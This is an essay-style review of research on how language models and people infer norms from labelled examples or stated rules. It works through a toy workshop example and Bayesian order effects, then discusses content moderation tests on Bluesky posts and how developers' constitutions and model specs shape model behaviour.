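Leaving the hand saw on its shelf satisfies all three workshop rules, but doing nothing isn't always safe. If the newcomer finds someone else's drill in the yard, leaving it there would break the widest rule, and bringing it in might break a rule against touching other people's work. Asking is more valuable when every option might break a rule.

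*Clarify When Necessary* (2023) similarly treats an ambiguous request as a probability distribution over what the user might mean. A system needs an accurate distribution to avoid asking unnecessary questions. But a model that can recognize ambiguity may still not ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could recognize ambiguous factual questions when told to look for ambiguity, but otherwise they rarely revealed their uncertainty. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

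*What Did They Mean?* (2026) is more closely related to norms. GPT, Gemini and Claude models gave advice on unclear social situations, such as whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it. Of the 72 responses, 63 recommended an action that assumed one interpretation, often after expressing uncertainty. All 18 responses about workplace hierarchy recommended such an action. But acting under uncertainty isn't necessarily a mistake. For the debt, Gemini suggested a gentle conversation with the friend, which could show whether the friend had forgotten.

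None of these studies had a model learn a norm from labeled cases and then decide whether to ask about a new case. Models that settle early on a single wrong norm, as some did in NormGym, would be unlikely to ask. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) found that reasoning makes models' inferences more like people's, but that models still gather evidence differently, so improving how they update may not improve their questions. A direct test would give a model the workshop's reprimands and the three costs, and let it take the saw, leave it or ask a member. If the cost of asking is raised from 1 to 3, the model should stop asking, since leaving the saw never costs more than 2.

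## Whether the order of the examples matters

Suppose the newcomer watches three people carry hand saws out of the workshop. The members reprimand one of them and say nothing to the other two. As before, members reprimand people for 80% of violations and 1% of permitted acts, so a reprimand multiplies the odds that taking hand saws is banned by 80, and a silence multiplies them by about 0.2. The table gives the probability that a newcomer assigns to a ban after seeing the reprimand first and after seeing it last.

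| Cases seen | Reprimand, silence, silence | Silence, silence, reprimand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The newcomers disagree sharply after two cases and agree exactly after three, because multiplying the same numbers gives the same product in any order. This holds for any set of hypotheses if the cases are independent given the rule, meaning that someone who knew the rule couldn't use one case to predict another. The joint probability of the cases is then

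p(d₁, …, dₙ) = Σ p(h) × p(d₁ | h) × … × p(dₙ | h), over every h

and reordering the cases doesn't change it. Statisticians call this property exchangeability. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti gives roughly the converse: a learner whose predictions are exchangeable behaves like a Bayesian with some prior over hidden rules.

Order is a useful test because it doesn't depend on the prior, which a researcher has to guess or measure for most comparisons with a Bayesian model. With any prior, a Bayesian who treats the examples as independent given the rule should give the same answer regardless of their order.

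### When order carries information

The workshop's members might also change their rules. Suppose there is a 10% chance between one case and the next that they drop a ban on hand saws or introduce one. The newcomer who saw the reprimand first should now give a probability of only 0.24 that a ban is in force, because the two silences that followed suggest that the members have dropped it. The newcomer who saw the reprimand last should give 0.94, because a reprimand after two silences suggests a new ban.

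Order also matters when someone chooses it. A teacher may start with the clearest violation and save an exception for the end. In a conversation, a member may say that chisels are forbidden and then add, "Sorry, I meant the engraver." The messages would make no sense in reverse order. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves that the ideal predictor ignores the order of independent examples, but notes that this may not hold if the learner picks each new case based on earlier answers.

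Language models train on a lot of text in which later statements correct earlier ones, so some sensitivity to order is probably useful. A fair test should therefore tell the model that the examples are in random order.

Models can learn when the order of examples matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments. When people had picked the odd one out of three objects, the order of earlier trials barely affected the models' predictions. Order did affect the predictions when people had chosen between sooner and later rewards, as it should have, because each offer depended on the previous answer.

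### Predictions that drift

A model can give the same answer for every order of the examples without being Bayesian. Suppose a model is given ten cases of people carrying out hand saws, six of which led to a reprimand. It predicts the next verdict by squaring the odds, so it uses 36 to 16 instead of 6 to 4 and gives a reprimand a probability of 0.692. Shuffling the ten cases doesn't change this. Adding a hypothetical eleventh case changes the prediction to 0.754 if that case led to a reprimand and 0.590 if it didn't. Weighted by the model's own probabilities for the two verdicts, these predictions average 0.703. In a Bayesian model, the average would equal the original prediction, because no new data has been observed.

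A Bayesian who treats the cases as exchangeable can't do this. Write q(D) for the probability that the next person carrying a hand saw draws a reprimand, given the cases D so far. Then

q(D) = q(D) × q(D, reprimand) + (1 − q(D)) × q(D, silence)

Under the martingale property, today's prediction equals the average of tomorrow's possible predictions, weighted by how likely the learner thinks each one is. The newcomer at the start of this section gives a reprimand a probability of 0.54. That rises to 0.80 after a reprimand or falls to 0.24 after a silence, and the weighted average is still 0.54. Every exchangeable learner has this property, so a learner that lacks it can't be exchangeable.

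Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for the martingale property directly. They used three kinds of artificial data:

- coin flips with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads
- numbers drawn from a normal distribution
- short patient records in words, where 70% of patients with a symptom had a disease, compared with 30% of those without it

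They gave each model 50 to 100 observations and had it continue the series many times. If the property holds, later values in the continuations should have the same average as earlier ones. They compared the results with continuations from a Bayesian model. The language models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4.

On coin flips, most models passed when they added 25 flips to a series of 50, although GPT-4 often failed. The models failed more often when they added 100. On the normal data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. On the patient records, both models that Falck and colleagues report also failed. In a separate coin-flip check, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became certain more slowly than a Bayesian would as the data grew, and GPT-3.5 was too confident when it had little data. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

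The failures on long continuations are the least convincing evidence. A model that goes wrong on 1% of steps will go wrong at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. Falck and colleagues recognize this and rely mainly on short continuations. The failures on normal data and patient records occurred in continuations only half as long as the data, so they are good evidence that these models weren't exactly Bayesian. But all the models are old, and none of the checks shuffled the examples in a prompt.

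*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to models' reasoning. A second model rated the view expressed at the start and end of each piece of reasoning. The questions included forecasts, decisions on academic papers and value-laden claims from an online debate forum. Across models and prompts, a model's starting view predicted which way it would move, usually further toward the side it already favored. This is weaker evidence against Bayesian updating than it seems, because a forecaster whose prior is too hesitant can show the same pattern while updating correctly. If it starts at 60% when 80% would be right, it will tend to move further in the same direction as evidence comes in.

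### Bayesian on average

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exactly Bayesian, but ask how much worse this makes their predictions. They use an argument from data compression, where a predictor's log loss is the number of bits needed to store the verdicts using its predictions. They measure the difference as the number of extra bits the model needs compared with a Bayesian.

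Let b be the Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction when the examples are in order g, and q̄ the average of its predictions over all orders. Write KL for the expected number of extra bits. Chlon and colleagues prove that

average of KL(b, q_g) over orders = KL(b, q̄) + J

where J is never negative. J is the price of using one arbitrary order instead of averaging.

For example, suppose the correct probability that a hand saw is forbidden is 0.5, and a model answers 0.8 with the examples in one order and 0.2 in the other. Each answer adds 0.32 bits of loss, but their average is correct, so J accounts for all of the added loss. A second model that answers 0.55 and 0.45 adds only 0.007 bits. Both models fail a strict test of exchangeability, but only the first model's failure is large enough to matter.

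Chlon and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-14B predict the next symbol in random sequences. After 256 symbols, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for the 7B model and 0.011 bits for the 14B model with two possible symbols, and 0.039 and 0.022 bits with four. Before calculating the loss, they mixed 1% uniform guessing into the models' predictions, which limits the loss from any single overconfident prediction.

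These results are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues because Chlon and colleagues scored the next symbol after real data, while Falck and colleagues let models build on their own output. A gap of 0.02 bits per symbol is tiny for one prediction, but over 100 symbols it would add up to 2 bits. A Bayesian would then typically give the whole sequence about four times the probability that the model gives it, and a statistical test with many sequences could easily detect that difference. The gap could therefore matter a lot if someone has the model simulate a year in the workshop, even though it matters little for a single question about a hand saw.

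The coding argument therefore supports the claim that models predict nearly as efficiently as a Bayesian, but not that their answers match a posterior. It is also less reassuring for norms, which people learn from a few cases. With four possible symbols, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over orders, differed from the Bayesian ones by 0.116 bits after four symbols and by 0.005 bits after 256. With two possible symbols, the gap after four symbols was already small, at 0.011 bits. Someone who asks a model once also uses only one order, so they get 0.8 or 0.2 rather than the average.

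Chlon and colleagues also traced the order effects to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks each token's position. Small transformers they trained without it gave the same predictions in every order. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position numbers at each example cut the variation between orders about 21-fold and made predictions slightly worse. But when the task depended on which example came first, the same change made predictions much worse. A model also needs to use order to follow a correction, because the correction replaces something that came before it.

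Training can also reduce the effect of order without removing positions. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) tested a transformer trained specifically for Bayesian prediction, and shuffling its 20 examples made very little difference.

### Order effects in people

People's moral judgments also depend on the order of the cases they consider. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found this in professional philosophers as well as in other people. They used cases about double effect, acts and omissions, and moral luck, where equally careless people cause different amounts of harm.

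*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* looked for limits to the effect among 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two versions of the trolley problem on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In one version, someone diverts a runaway boxcar by flipping a switch, and in the other, someone stops it by pushing a person into its path or dropping a person there through a trapdoor.

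| Judgment | Switch case first | Switch case second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating of flipping the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Rated pushing and flipping the switch the same | 24% | 45% |
| Rated dropping and flipping the switch the same | 46% | 70% |

The shift of a full point on the scale is fairly large, about 0.6 standard deviations. Judgments of pushing moved much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. Philosophers were no less affected than the others. Making people wait 15 seconds and asking them to consider other versions of the case did not reduce the effect. Among 99 philosophy professors specializing in ethics, the share who rated the two cases the same rose from 26% to 56% when the switch came second. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later studies confirmed order effects in philosophers.

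These results don't strictly show a failure of exchangeability. People who rate the switch second have already read about the push, so they have different information from people who rate it first. A fair comparison needs a question asked after both cases, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman included one about whether harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect. In 2012, 62% or 46% of philosophers agreed that it is, depending on the order of the cases. In the later study, 59% or 62% agreed, which is no clear difference.

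Still, a philosopher who knows the trolley problem well probably learns little from reading about the push again. A more natural explanation is that people want their second answer to be consistent with their first. They have just condemned killing one person to save five, so they are less comfortable approving of it a minute later.

Changing the order of questions doesn't always affect people's judgments. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), people judged 25 scenarios about rule-breaking and also answered detailed questions about each. Asking those questions before or after the moral judgment made no detectable difference in any scenario. People therefore don't provide a fixed standard for order effects, since they show them in some cases and not others. A language model with no order effects might be more Bayesian than people but less like them.

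### Order effects in models' judgments

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models act as the court in trials from London's Old Bailey. The models saw the evidence in three rounds and decided after each round whether to convict. The evidence most favorable to the prosecution came first in one version and last in the other. By the third round, a model had seen the same evidence in both versions.

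All six models convicted more often when the prosecution's evidence came first, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues compare this to the human tendency to stick with an early impression. But they also report that the models were partly unaffected by order. Much of the difference in the early rounds was justified, because the models had seen different evidence in each version. After the first round, for instance, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases in one version and 22% in the other. Only the third round tests whether order matters. By then the models had already given two verdicts, so they may have been defending those, as people seem to do with the boxcar. Showing all the evidence at once, in either order, would rule out that explanation.

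The order of questions can matter too. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, people and models estimated the probability that a man or woman who had spoken to air traffic control was a pilot rather than a flight attendant. Some first estimated how often pilots and flight attendants speak to air traffic control. Doing so changed the probability estimates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not those of people.

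In a similar problem about doctors, nurses and surgery, the order of the questions did affect people's answers, though less than it affected the models'. Claude gave a probability of 100% in all 210 trials where it had first estimated how often nurses perform surgery, compared with a median of 95% otherwise. The models almost always estimated this frequency as zero, so Bayes' rule requires an answer of 100%. Making the estimate first therefore brought Claude's answers closer to its stated beliefs. An order effect shows that at least one of a model's answers is wrong by its own standards, but it doesn't show which one.

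Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with moral material in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of short stories and asked which act was morally worse. The act in each story violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or not causing physical harm. The researchers used six sets of stories of differing severity and presented every pair in both orders. They checked whether each model's choices fitted a single ranking of the principles.

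Reversing the pairs changed the ranking, or changed how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and story set. For Grok on one story set, physical harm dropped from the worst violation to the second least bad. The figure of 26 somewhat exaggerates the instability, because seven principles make 21 pairs and a flip in one close pair is enough to change the ranking. The models also answered without reasoning first. But in 8 of the combinations, reversing the pairs changed whether the choices fitted any ranking.

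Wasson and colleagues reordered the two options in a question, not a set of labeled cases. No published study seems to have tested whether the order of moral examples labeled with verdicts changes how a model judges a new act. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of models' advice in dilemmas about honesty, mentions but doesn't investigate the related question of whether answers would shift if the dilemmas came as examples in a prompt or as part of a sequence. It notes that people often judge a bad deed less harshly after reading about a worse one.

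Such a study would be easy to run. The prompt could describe three acts that a community condemned and three that it allowed, state that the order is random, and ask about a seventh act. The researchers would use perhaps 20 orders and repeat each several times. Half the orders should end with a condemned act, to detect a model that just repeats the last verdict. People could do the same task, with each person seeing one order.

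### Averaging over orders

The obvious way to reduce order effects is to ask the same question with the examples in several orders and average the probabilities. If the order carries no information, Chlon and colleagues' formula guarantees that the averaged prediction's log loss, in bits, is no higher than the average log loss of the single orders. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that averaging over orders made predictions behave more like a Bayesian's.

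The computation needed to test every order grows quickly with the number of examples. Three examples have 6 possible orders, but eight have 40,320, so researchers average the results over a sample of orders. Using 16 orders means running the model 16 times for every question.

Averaging over different orders of the examples can help very little. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,200 multiple-choice questions, each with eight worked examples in 16 random orders. Averaging raised accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1%, which could easily be chance. After averaging, the model still got 359 questions wrong, including 319 that it had got wrong in every order. Averaging helped more when the model had to answer from separate pieces of evidence, saving about 0.15 bits per token, but only about 0.014 for Llama-3.1-8B.

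Averaging can't correct an error that all the orders share. If the correct probability for the hand saw is 0.5 and a model answers 0.9 in one order and 0.7 in the other, the average is 0.8, which is still too high. Averaging removes about 0.11 of the 0.43 extra bits. The rest of the error might come from a wrong prior or a missing hypothesis, and shuffling the examples wouldn't correct either.

Averaging can also hide inconsistency in a model's choices. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over both orders and all six story sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent moral ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking didn't match the ranking in any individual set. Part of the mismatch may come from combining stories of different severity, but the average alone made these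 models look far more stable than they were.

An average of 0.5 across orders could come from a model that is unsure in every order whether the hand saw is banned, or from one that is confident of a ban in half of the orders and confident that there is none in the other half. Researchers who average should therefore also report how much the answers varied between orders.

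## Showing examples or stating the rule

The workshop's members could save the newcomer most of this guesswork by saying, "Don't take tools outside." A learner with no prior expectations would need a verdict on each of the 24 kinds of event to work out the rule. That one sentence can replace all 24 verdicts, provided the newcomer understands it exactly as the members meant it.

The four-word sentence is ambiguous. "Take" might or might not cover leaving a drill in the yard, and a member who says "tools" could be thinking only of power tools. A Bayesian learner therefore treats the sentence as evidence and considers how probable it would be under each rule. Suppose a member who objects to people carrying any tool out would use these words 90% of the time, and one who objects to any tool being outside would use them 45% of the time. A member who cares only about power tools would usually say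 so, and would use these words only 5% of the time. The table gives the results with equal priors.

| What the newcomer has heard or seen | Probability that carrying out a hand saw is forbidden | Probability that leaving someone else's drill outside is forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Three random violations, all with power tools | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| "Don't take tools outside" | 0.96 | 0.32 |
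| The sentence, then the three violations | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| The sentence, then "leaving someone else's drill there is fine" | 0.95 | 0 |

The sentence nearly settles the question about the hand saw but hardly affects the one about the abandoned drill. If three violations with power tools follow, the newcomer's probability that "tools" meant power tools rises from 0.04 to 0.30. A single permission settles the question about the drill because the sentence left that case unclear.

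### How people teach a rule

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, had pairs of people, a teacher and a learner, play a game in which the learner collected shapes, some of which added a point and others subtracted one. Only the teacher could see the values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent the learner chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. The shapes differed in color, outline and fill, making eight kinds, and at the end the learner had to give the value of each. In the easiest version, a single feature decided the value. A harder version used a rule such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes".

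Among the 208 pairs who finished, learners who received messages knew more of the values than those who watched, and their advantage grew as the rule became more complex. Learners who watched also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one, though this difference was only just statistically significant. A Bayesian would expect this if people's priors favor simple rules.

In a second experiment with 284 pairs, some teachers could see which objects were good but not their color, outline or fill. Those who taught in writing had to use descriptions such as "top left" instead of "blue", and their learners did much worse. Even with the easiest rule, these pairs scored lower than pairs who used demonstrations. Hiding these features made no difference to teachers who demonstrated, since they only had to collect the good objects. Teaching in words therefore requires a vocabulary that both people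 can apply to the same things.

The demonstrations were probably less informative than they could have been. In 75% of them, the teacher got the highest possible score for the round instead of picking objects that would distinguish one likely rule from another. This may explain some of the advantage of words.

Teachers can also leave things out when they use words. In an earlier study with almost the same title, *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers immediately told learners about the most valuable objects, but mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless. Artificial agents that have to invent their own ways of teaching show a pattern similar to that of people. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), demonstrations worked better on easy tasks and language on hard ones.

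In *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019) measured how much gets lost when one person learns a concept from examples and then explains it to another. They divided 224 people into pairs of a teacher and a student. The teacher clicked through 50 pictures of creatures to find out which belonged to an invented species, then described the species to the student in a chat. Both then took the same test on 50 new pictures.

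The students had seen no labeled examples, but they were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers. They also spent 57 seconds less on learning, although some of the teachers' time went on compulsory clicking. The teachers also passed on their mistakes. Students disagreed with their own teacher on about 11 of the 50 pictures, and with other teachers of the same species on about 13.5.

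Most of the messages about the species either made general statements, such as "they have saber teeth", or used words like "all" and "some". Students could also reply, unlike the learners in the experiments by Sumers and colleagues. The pairs exchanged 1,751 follow-up messages about the species, compared with 1,012 unprompted explanations. Much of the success may therefore have come from clearing up whatever was vague in the first explanation.

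None of these experiments involved norms. Most people apply words for wings and colors in the same way, but two people who both know the word "rude" can disagree about whether a remark is rude.

### Moderating posts by rule and by precedent

Social media companies have to apply words like "rude" millions of times. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of teaching a model to do this, using 4,000 posts from Bluesky. A thousand were random, a thousand had been flagged by Bluesky, and a thousand closely resembled flagged posts but had no flag. The rest came from organizations such as newspapers and universities and were almost certainly harmless. Two of the researchers judged every post, and a third settled disagreements they couldn't resolve by discussion.

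In one set of tests, the models received up to three parts of Bluesky's policy:

- short definitions of labels such as "threat" and "self-harm" (242 words)
- the reasons and principles behind the policy (1,574 words)
- detailed rules on what each label covers, with exceptions (1,198 words)

In the other set, they received ten of Bluesky's past decisions for each label, plus ten harmless posts. The researchers picked random decisions, decisions on the most typical posts for each label, or decisions on the posts most similar to the one under review.

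The table shows results on the random posts, with either the full policy or typical past decisions. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe posts that the model flagged. F1 combines the two.

| System | Precision, with policy | Recall, with policy | F1, with policy | Precision, with decisions | Recall, with decisions | F1, with decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
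| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own system scored 0.22, because it flagged only 12% of the unsafe posts.

The tie between 0.60 and 0.59 is uncertain because only 27 of the 1,000 random posts were unsafe, so one more missed post lowers recall by almost four percentage points. The posts that Bluesky had flagged add little evidence, because the researchers judged 83.7% of them unsafe. A system that flagged everything would score 0.91 on those posts, and Gemini scored 0.92 with the policy and 0.93 with past decisions.

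The unflagged posts that resembled flagged ones provide the best comparison. About 35% of them were unsafe, and flagging everything would score only 0.51. Gemini scored 0.83 with the policy and 0.84 with past decisions, which is much better evidence that the two methods worked about equally well for Gemini. Gemma, an open model, also had similar scores with both, at 0.81 and 0.82, but other open models, such as Qwen, did worse with past decisions than with the policy.

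Two methods can also score equally but make different mistakes. When shown past decisions, Gemma and GPT-5.6 caught far more of the unsafe random posts but flagged more than twice as many posts as the researchers did. This may be because the examples included many violations but few, if any, near misses. The harmless examples came from organizations' accounts, so they looked nothing like a borderline joke or an angry reply. The detailed rules included exceptions, and adding them to the label definitions roughly halved how often models flagged posts.

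The most similar past decisions produced the worst results, even though a lawyer would look for exactly those precedents. The researchers drew them only from flagged posts, so even a harmless post appeared next to the flagged posts it most resembled. That resemblance isn't evidence of a violation, since the search would have found the closest flagged posts whatever the new post contained. A model that judges by similarity would be misled, as would a newcomer who asked about a hand saw and heard only about the most similar tools that had caused trouble.

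Past decisions also made Gemma about 6.5 times slower than the full policy did, and they roughly tripled the cost of using Gemini and GPT-5.6. This was mainly because many of the decisions included images.

### Familiar norms and faulty precedents

The models had already learned most of what Bluesky's policy covers. They could recognize a threat without reading 3,000 words, so the policy and the past decisions mostly had to show which cases Bluesky counts as violations. The tie is therefore weak evidence about norms that a model couldn't have learned beforehand. In NormGym, where the norms were arbitrary, GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when the researchers told it the norm as when it had to infer the norm from what it observed.

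*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this starting point matters. On short everyday cases, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 94% of the time both with five examples and with none. On disputes from a Reddit forum whose users decide who is at fault, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 60% when it saw five examples and reasoned briefly. Every other prompt tested with it, including examples alone, gave 49% or less. The examples came from the same collection as the test cases, so they could show how that forum's users assign blame, which a model can't work out from morality in general. These models are now old, and current ones may know the forum better.

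Bluesky's past decisions also contained errors. If the researchers were right that 16.3% of the flagged posts were harmless, about one in six random examples was mislabeled. Typical examples may have worked better partly because a post that resembles a typical threat is more likely to be a real one.

A learner can allow for such errors. Suppose the newcomer has heard "Don't take tools outside" and then finds a note that someone was allowed to take a hand saw outside. If one note in six is wrong, the newcomer should lower the probability that taking a hand saw outside is forbidden from 0.96 to 0.84. A newcomer who trusted every note would lower it to zero.

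But the researchers judged posts strictly by the written definitions, without expert moderators, so what they counted as an error might not be one by Bluesky's standard. If Bluesky's moderators apply the label "rude" more broadly than its definition, a model that learned their practice perfectly would lose points. The scoring therefore favored the written policy, so the result for past decisions is more impressive than a tie under neutral scoring would be.

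Gemma and Qwen didn't interpret the written policy the same way either. When they disagreed about a post, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. In disputes over whether a post was rude or safe, Gemma would cite the definition of "rude" and Qwen the exceptions. Two of the researchers judged these disputes independently and agreed on which model had decided better only 40% of the time. Adding more text might not fix this, because the prompt already included both the definition and its exceptions.

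### How varied the examples should be

People act differently when they are teaching a task than when they are just doing it, so they give different examples. *Showing Versus Doing* compared the two on a grid with colored tiles, where the learner didn't know which colors were safe. People who were showing the task visited a wider variety of colored tiles and spent more of their moves on colored tiles. Computer programs that learn from demonstrations also learned more from the people who were trying to teach.

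This supports varying whatever the learner is unsure about, but not variety for its own sake. In the Bluesky tests, most models did better with typical examples than with random ones, although random examples are more varied. Suppose a member wants to teach the rule against carrying any tool out. Forbidding the drill, the sander, the jigsaw and the engraver varies the tool, but all three workshop rules forbid those acts. The member could identify the rule with just two other examples, one showing that carrying out a hand saw is forbidden and one showing that leaving someone else's drill outside is permitted.

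The same two cases could mislead a learner who takes them for a random sample, so the member should mention choosing them to show where the rule begins and ends.

### Rules inside a hierarchy of instructions

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that a community should not rely on pasting its rules into a prompt. A community might do this if stating a rule takes less effort than showing examples and works about as well. They ran no experiment. The first of their two arguments is technical. A community's rules are only one layer of the instructions a model receives, and the model's developer controls the layers above. A rule that looks firm may have no effect if it conflicts with an instruction in those higher layers.

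A community's volunteer moderators argue over difficult posts, hear appeals and revise the rules as the group changes. If a model takes over, they lose practice at this, and may start to word the rules for the model instead of for one another. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human moderators.

This second argument applies to past decisions as much as to written rules. If moderators stop deciding cases, they stop producing new examples too. One advantage of written rules is that a community that changes its mind can edit a sentence instead of finding and relabeling every example the change affects.

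### What developers write for their own models

Developers write the top layer of instructions, and they also have to choose between rules, reasons and examples. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority on this. The document relies mostly on good judgment rather than clear rules. Anthropic argues that rules can fail to anticipate a situation and that experienced professionals don't work from rigid checklists. The document keeps a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, and tries to explain the reasoning behind them. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, it also ranks its priorities and gives many examples of decisions.

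A reason also gives evidence about what a rule-giver wants. If the member says, "Don't take tools outside, because rain ruins them," the newcomer should bring in the abandoned drill and needn't worry about the covered porch. But the newcomer might also conclude that tools can go out on a dry day, which the member may not want. Hard constraints make sense where such a conclusion would be dangerous.

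The Bluesky tests are a small check on how much reasons help. Adding the reasons behind the policy to the label definitions improved the results, especially for the Qwen models, but the detailed rules improved every model and generally helped more. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need principles for "novel situations". The Bluesky study doesn't refute this, because it didn't test such situations and its posts were mostly of kinds that the rules had anticipated. The study also put the reasons in a prompt, while Anthropic trains on them.

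Training turns principles back into examples. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution to generate training data and to rank responses. The model then learns from cases that a person or another model has judged by the principles. To find out what the reasons behind the principles add, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same judged cases, including the reasons for only one copy, and test both on cases where a rule's reason and its wording call for opposite judgments.

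OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should be able to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a case, while staying faithful to what people intend. OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and minimizing harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style and added a default of following relevant social norms. OpenAI has therefore moved some way toward Anthropic's approach, though it keeps an explicit chain of command for conflicts between instructions.

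The Model Spec also teaches through examples. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't show what to do in hard cases. Forbidding a fourth power tool has the same problem. If every plausible reading of a principle gives the same answer, the example can't help a model choose between the readings. Such examples can still show the expected tone or catch a badly confused model, but a reader who already understands the principle learns little from them.

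Both companies let operators, the businesses that deploy a model in their own products, give the model instructions. According to The Decoder, Claude weighs instructions from Anthropic, operators and users. Anthropic can also add guidelines on specific matters such as medical advice, but these should never conflict with the constitution. At OpenAI, developers direct their applications within boundaries that the company sets, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. A workshop that used a model to answer members' questions could therefore state its tool rule and expect the model to follow it, but couldn't override the AI company's limits.

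These rankings apply most clearly to stated instructions. If an operator instead pastes in 50 past decisions, the model has to infer both the rule and whether it is supposed to follow it. The way a prompt frames examples can matter a lot. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini imitated harmful answers when the prompt presented them as demonstrations, but hardly at all when it presented them as documents.

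### When to use a rule, examples or both

Stating the rule works better when the teacher and the learner use its words in the same way, when the rule combines several conditions, or when it changes often. Showing examples works better when people can recognize violations but can't say what they have in common, or when the written rule differs from what the group enforces. The two methods leave different things unspecified, and the model's prior fills those gaps.

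| What the newcomer gets | What the prior still has to settle |
| --- | --- |
| The rule in words | Whether "tools" includes an extension cord, and whether "take" includes leaving |
| Past reprimands | How far the rule extends beyond them |
| The reason for the rule | Whether the rule still applies when the reason doesn't |
| The rule and a few borderline cases | Cases that nobody thought to mention |

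A statement can also overcome a strong prior faster than examples can. In the village where people welcome guests with insults, a traveler who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the custom needed seven scoldings to find it likely. Suppose every villager would describe the custom if it existed, and one in 10,000 would invent it as a joke if it didn't. A single description then brings the odds to 10 to 1 in favor. If one in 100 would make that joke, the odds are still 10 to 1 against, and hearing the description again from the same person adds almost nothing. The effect of a rule stated in a prompt therefore depends on how likely the model treats the prompt's writer as being to tell the truth.

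Even a trusted statement of a rule may not change what a model does. Most of the models in CORDA wouldn't push someone off a footbridge, although the ranking in their prompt required it. Examples might not work any better there, since the models may already have understood the ranking.

Training can also make a model harder to redirect with a stated rule. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to detect a fixed list of harms. Its F1 on the random posts was 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the ordinary Llama model it came from scored 0.44 with the same policy. They attribute this to the fixed list, but Shieldstral, a safety model that its developers trained to accept different policies, also scored lower than the ordinary model behind it (0.13 compared with 0.35) and flagged 34% of the random posts. A more likely cause for both is that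 they learned to label posts harmful too often, perhaps because harmful material was much more common in their training than on Bluesky.

For most operators, it is sensible to state the rule and then test how the model applies it. The workshop's members could give a model their sentence about tools and have it judge 20 cases, including the extension cord, the covered porch and the abandoned drill. They would then correct the wrong verdicts and add those cases to the prompt as examples. This takes far less work than adding a hundred past decisions, and the examples address cases where the model's verdicts differ from the members'. Reviewing the verdicts might also reveal that the members disagree with each other about some cases, such as the porch.
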